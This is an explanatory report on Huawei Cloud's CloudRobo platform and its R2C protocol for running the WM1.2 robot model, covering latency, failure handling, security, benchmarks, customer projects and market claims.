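For CloudRobo-WM1.2 to make a robot move a cup, other software has to collect the camera images, pass them to the processor that runs the model, and turn the model's output into motor commands. Huawei Cloud's CloudRobo platform can do this over a network through a protocol called Robot-to-Cloud (R2C), which sends observations to the cloud and action commands back to the robot.

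Most public details of R2C come from *具身智能开发平台 CloudRobo SDK 参考* (2026), Huawei Cloud's manual for the software that robot owners install. Huawei Cloud issued it on 30 June, months before WM1.2, and none of its examples uses the model. The launch coverage doesn't confirm that WM1.2 runs over R2C, though this would be the obvious route for customers without their own Ascend chips.

Huawei Cloud introduced the protocol in September 2025 with 20 partners, including the robot makers Flexiv and Galaxea, Huanqiu reported. By then, three related national standards for data collection, data generation and the communication interface had reached the project stage. Zhang Ping'an argued that a robot with its intelligence in the cloud can be lighter and cheaper and use less power. However, such a robot depends on its connection to the cloud.

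### From recordings to a running model

Suppose a manufacturer wants its own arm to put cups on trays. Its staff connect the arm to an ordinary PC, record demonstrations and convert them to the format the model requires. They then post-train the model, test it and start it as a cloud service.

On CloudRobo, a file called r2c.json links the robot's data to the model's inputs and outputs. The inputs can be joint or hand positions, colour or depth images, and a written instruction. The file also lists which output number goes to which joint. In Huawei Cloud's example, the model produces 100 time steps of seven numbers each, for six joints and a gripper. Further software would have to convert between this format and the 96 numbers WM1.2 uses for robot movement.

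Naming each joint helps prevent a wrist angle from being sent to the gripper, but the file can still be wrong. If a training dataset has no r2c.json, the platform copies the one that came with the original model. If the new arm uses the same joint names as the old one but counts rotation in the opposite direction, the copied file would have a valid format, but the arm would turn the wrong way.

CloudRobo also has tools for checking the data and the trained model. According to Huanqiu, developers can examine how the objects and movements in a dataset are distributed, which could reveal that the cup was nearly always on the left. They can also test different policies through a common interface. On a real robot, they can switch between two models and compare their records. For a fair comparison, they would still have to put the cup in the same places for each model and count the successes.

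The June software supports six robots: four arms, Galaxea's R1 humanoid and a four-legged robot. For other machines, Huawei Cloud suggests using an AI coding agent to write the connection software, starting from a small working program and three movements known to be safe. Faulty code could make the robot hit something, so users should first switch on a "dry run", which records commands without carrying them out. This approach makes Huawei Cloud's promise of connecting a robot within hours plausible, at least for robots with well-documented software.

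### One control cycle

A cycle begins when the cameras take a picture and the arm reports its joint positions. The PC compresses and uploads this observation, the model computes an action chunk, and the cloud sends it back. Software on the PC then translates the chunk into commands for that particular arm.

Compressing camera images makes uploading them much faster. Huawei Cloud's example cameras produce images of 640 × 480 pixels, each 0.92 megabytes in uncompressed colour. At 20 megabits per second, uploading one image from each of two cameras would take 0.74 seconds uncompressed, or 0.04 seconds if each image were compressed to 50 kilobytes.

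The table shows an illustrative delay budget in milliseconds. The computing times assume the processor from the earlier example, which sustains 100 trillion operations per second, and the other figures are plausible values for a good connection. Huawei Cloud has not published measured delays for WM1.2.

| Step | Least demanding mode | Most demanding mode |
|---|---|---|
| Take and compress the images | 30 | 30 |
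| Upload 100 kilobytes | 40 | 40 |
| Travel through the network, both ways | 30 | 30 |
| Run the model | 40 | 440 |
| Unpack the actions and start moving | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 550 |

A robot that needs 20 actions per second would get only about seven in the faster mode and two in the slower one if it had to request each action separately. Action chunks solve this problem by supplying many actions per request. But a robot that finishes a 16-action chunk before requesting the next would move for 0.8 seconds and then, in the slower mode, stand still for 0.55 seconds.

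With *asynchronous inference*, which R2C supports, the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk. Let $L$ be the total delay, $f$ the number of actions per second and $h$ the number of actions in a chunk. A chunk starts from the moment the cameras took the picture, so it is already $L$ seconds old when it arrives. If the PC sends the next observation at that moment, the chunk must last for another $L$ seconds:

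$$h \ge 2Lf$$

At 20 actions per second, the faster mode needs chunks of at least 6 actions and the slower one needs 22. A 16-action chunk would run out 0.3 seconds too early in the slower mode.

Longer chunks prevent such pauses but make the robot follow older plans. The 100-step chunk in the manual would last five seconds at this rate. Replacing the chunk early helps, but even a new one is based on an old image. A cup sliding at 10 centimetres per second moves 5.5 centimetres during a 550-millisecond delay, far enough for the gripper to miss it. LingBot-VA compensates by predicting the scene from the actions already under way. It is not known whether WM1.2 does the same.

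The fastest part of the control runs near the robot. With the manual's settings, the UR5e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, runs at 500 control steps per second, or 25 for each action in this example. A brief network delay therefore doesn't interrupt motor control, as long as the PC still has actions to carry out.

Zhidongxi reports that Huawei Cloud's gateway can keep more than 1,000 robots connected at once. Running the model for that many robots takes much more computing power than keeping them connected. If each of 1,000 robots requests a new chunk every 0.8 seconds, the model has to run 1,250 times per second. This would occupy about 50 of the example processors in the least demanding mode and about 550 in the most demanding one, with no spare capacity for busy periods.

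### Lost connections, wrong predictions and bad updates

If the connection fails, the robot needs a rule for handling its remaining actions. If the PC has stored the full 100-step chunk, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, the limit in the UR5e settings, could travel 1.25 metres before the actions run out. With 16 actions stored, it could travel 20 centimetres.

The right response to a lost connection depends on the robot. An arm above a workbench can usually stop, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall. Huawei Cloud leaves the response to whoever connects the robot and advises them to complete it after the joints, cameras and gripper work. The manual specifies no default response and no time after which the robot must stop waiting. By default, a task ends after 100 runs of the model or ten minutes, but these limits are far too long to protect anyone from a robot that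 has lost its connection.

The model's prediction may also be wrong when every part of the system is working normally. If it places the cup three centimetres too far away, the arm will carry out the wrong movement precisely. Speed limits reduce the damage without depending on the model, and the settings for Flexiv's arm also include a force limit of 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. An operator can stop the UR5e from the keyboard or with the physical emergency button. These precautions are useful in a supervised test, but a factory with dozens of robots can't have someone watching every arm.

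According to Zhidongxi, Huawei Cloud also lists "risk sensing" and "autonomous recovery" among the platform's capabilities. The report doesn't explain how they work or give the share of dangers detected, the number of false alarms or the time a robot takes to recover. One possible method is to compare the scene WM1.2 predicted with the next camera image and stop the robot if they differ too much. This would only work in the modes that output a predicted scene, and there is no evidence that CloudRobo does this.

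In November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and several universities presented a robot safety test with more than 20,000 cases, according to a report from the state broadcaster CCTV on National Business Daily's website. In one case, the instruction was to lay a lamp's power cord across a burning candle. One robot did not move, while another carried out the instruction smoothly and accurately and received a score of zero. The report includes no result for WM1.2, whose two benchmark scores measure only whether a robot completes its task. In the BAAI test, the models produce videos of the actions they would take, so a robot that chooses safely in a video may still have an accident in a workshop.

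R2C has better-documented protection against intruders. It encrypts the connection with TLS, the method that protects most websites, and supports mutual TLS, in which the robot's PC and the cloud each prove their identity with a certificate. When registering the robot, the owner downloads the file needed for this, which includes a private key. The owner can choose whether to protect the key with a password, and Huawei Cloud accepts passwords of a single character. Someone who copied an unprotected file could probably connect in the robot's place and send the model false images. Authentication also doesn't ensure that commands from the genuine server are safe.

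A faulty model update can cause failures across a whole fleet of robots. Huawei Cloud says it can update models of several gigabytes within minutes, Zhidongxi reports. If 1,000 robots each made 100 attempts an hour, an update that raised the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent would cause 2,000 extra failures in the first hour. Updating ten robots first would limit that to 20, and the rise from 10 to 30 failures in 1,000 attempts would give the operator a clear reason to stop. The launch coverage doesn't mention gradual updates or a way to return to the previous version.

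The platform reads the r2c.json file when a user deploys a model, and later changes do not affect a service that is already running, even after a restart. This prevents someone from accidentally changing the joints' assignments during operation. But if an engineer corrects a faulty file and only restarts the service, it will still use the old version.

It may be hard to establish who was responsible after an accident. In *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Chen Wenhao, Yuan Shuyi and Li Shi (2026) point out that the robot maker, model developer, cloud provider and installer may all be different companies. A model update or a customer's settings can defeat safeguards that worked before. They recommend finding out who can update or stop the system remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct what happened. A factory using WM1.2 would have to settle these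 points with both Huawei Cloud and its robot supplier.

### Demonstrations and customers

At the November event, Huawei Cloud showed robots carrying goods continuously in an industrial setting and removing burrs (small rough edges left by machining) from bearings. In an unstaffed shop, robots put goods on shelves and gifts into a cabinet. Zhidongxi writes that all of these robots used WM1.2, so these demonstrations are the most direct public evidence that the model can control real machines.

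The report does not give success rates, the number of attempts or how often humans intervened. Deburring requires the tool to press on the metal with the right force, but the inputs described for WM1.2 are only visual data, the robot's own state and the instruction. A separate force controller or a springy tool may have regulated the pressure, in which case the model was responsible for only part of the result.

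One successful demonstration says very little about reliability. If a robot succeeds $n$ times in a row, the lowest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one success, the true success rate could be as low as 5 per cent, and after ten in a row, as low as 74 per cent. It takes 299 successes in a row to show that the rate is at least 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent rate may be too low for a long job. As Xinhua notes in *真实场景“上岗”后 机器人还要过几关* (2026), a robot that completes each action 99 per cent of the time completes ten in a row only about 90 per cent of the time.

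The same article includes evidence that is more useful because it comes from repeated work on a production site. Eight robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked for more than 64 hours over six days at an electronics factory in Nanchang and completed 64,828 operations with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, or about six failures. Xinhua doesn't explain what counts as one operation or how often people had to step in, so this figure is also an incomplete measure. Nothing comparable is available for WM1.2.

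Huawei Cloud's best-known customer project is a street-sweeping robot developed with Fulongma. Pre-sales opened on the day of the WM1.2 event, and the companies planned to launch the machine in Shanghai in December, according to TMTPost. Huawei Cloud supplies the self-driving tools, perception and planning models, software for running the system and Ascend computing. It says a world model helps the sweeper handle bad weather and sudden obstacles.

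Phoenix covered both announcements in one article, but neither Phoenix nor TMTPost identifies this world model as WM1.2. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Starts Presales of First Self-Driving Sanitation Vehicles With Fulongma* also mentions only "a world model". The sweeper may use a different model, since it mostly has to steer and choose its speed rather than handle objects.

Phoenix reports that Fulongma's 200-million-yuan contract with Huawei Cloud runs for three years and covers three-tonne and six-tonne vehicles. Pre-sales of the sweeper began only about two months after Fulongma announced the contract, so it may be based largely on earlier work. The coverage includes no test results for the sweeper, such as the distance it travels between human interventions.

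The partnership with the robot maker Yijiahe dates from July 2026, four months before the WM1.2 launch. Wu Xiaodong told Yicai that it would begin in the electricity industry because robots should first take over hard-to-fill jobs and dangerous work, such as repairs on live equipment. Yicai reports a plan for joint development but no deployed robots or results. Yijiahe may adopt WM1.2 later.

In September 2025, before WM1.2, Huanqiu reported that a robotics centre in Shanghai had achieved a success rate above 90 per cent in sorting tasks, using a mix of real recordings and data generated on CloudRobo. This is evidence for the platform's data tools rather than for the new model, and the article does not give the number of attempts.

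| Project | Does it use WM1.2? | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying, deburring and retail demonstrations | Yes, according to Zhidongxi | None |
| Fulongma sweeper | Not established | None |
| Yijiahe partnership | Not established; it began before the launch | None |
| Sorting in Shanghai | No, it took place over a year earlier | Success rate above 90 per cent, without the number of attempts |

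### EAI Bench

EAI Bench, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, is a suitable independent test. It tests models on real robots under common rules. Yicai reports that its industrial round ran from 20 September to 26 October 2026 and covered seven tasks, seven open-source models and three types of robot. CAICT counted 147 tests and 3,234 rounds.

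Every model appears to have attempted every task on every robot, since 7 × 7 × 3 is 147. Each combination would then have had 22 rounds on average. For a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points for one combination and 3.6 points for all 462 of its rounds combined. The test would therefore be good for comparing models overall, but much less reliable for choosing a model for one task on one arm.

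WM1.2 was almost certainly not among the seven models. The tests ended three weeks before Huawei Cloud presented it and five weeks before the weights became public, and Yicai's report mentions no result for it. In the notes summarised by CFi, analysts nevertheless say that EAI Bench makes the technology easier to verify. This is true of robot models in general, but the benchmark has not yet been used to verify anything about WM1.2.

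The weights are now available, so CAICT could include the model in a later round. Testing it on the three robot types would be especially useful because Huawei Cloud says WM1.2 can transfer what it learns between different robot bodies. Counting human interventions separately would show how much supervision a factory should expect.

### Selling computing to robot makers

Huawei Cloud makes no robots and earns money from companies that do. These companies rent chips to train models, then pay for computing whenever their robots run a model in the cloud. That income could last as long as the robots stay in use, which gives Huawei Cloud a reason to promote R2C. Robot makers have a reason to avoid running models in the cloud if a small processor inside the robot can do the same work. The June manual requires an Nvidia graphics card for running models on the connected PC.

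Huawei Cloud can provide its partners with much more than rented chips. Under the Fulongma contract, it is the only developer of the self-driving system and also deploys it, Phoenix reports. Wu compares the Yijiahe partnership to Huawei's work with the carmaker Seres. Huawei helps design, market and sell the cars, Seres builds them, and their Aito brand delivered 423,000 vehicles in 2025, according to Yicai. Wu added that Huawei Cloud was adopting this cooperative approach, not simply copying the car business.

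Huawei Cloud says 80 per cent of Chinese embodied-AI companies have chosen its Ascend cloud, but this may include some that used it only for a small project. The figure isn't a market share, because a company can use several cloud providers. Zhidongxi doesn't give the number of companies or the period.

Baidu, a Chinese competitor, also claims first place. Zhidongxi's *人形机器人席卷WRC，背后是什么基础设施在支撑？* (August 2026) cites reports from the research firms Omdia and IDC that rank Baidu's cloud first in the Chinese embodied-AI market, with more than twice the second-placed company's share. The article is very favourable to Baidu and does not explain how the firms measured market share.

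Both claims could be correct. In a market of 100 companies, 80 might each spend 10,000 yuan on Huawei Cloud and 40 might each spend 100,000 yuan on Baidu, with some using both. Huawei Cloud would then have twice as many customers, but Baidu would earn 4 million yuan to Huawei Cloud's 800,000. To show how much the industry depends on Ascend, Huawei Cloud would have to publish its revenue or the number of chip-hours its customers use.

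The market for running robots in factories is also still small. The same Zhidongxi article cites IDC's estimate that more than 85 per cent of the humanoid robots deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection or guiding visitors. For now, Huawei Cloud probably earns more from companies developing robots than from companies using them for industrial work.
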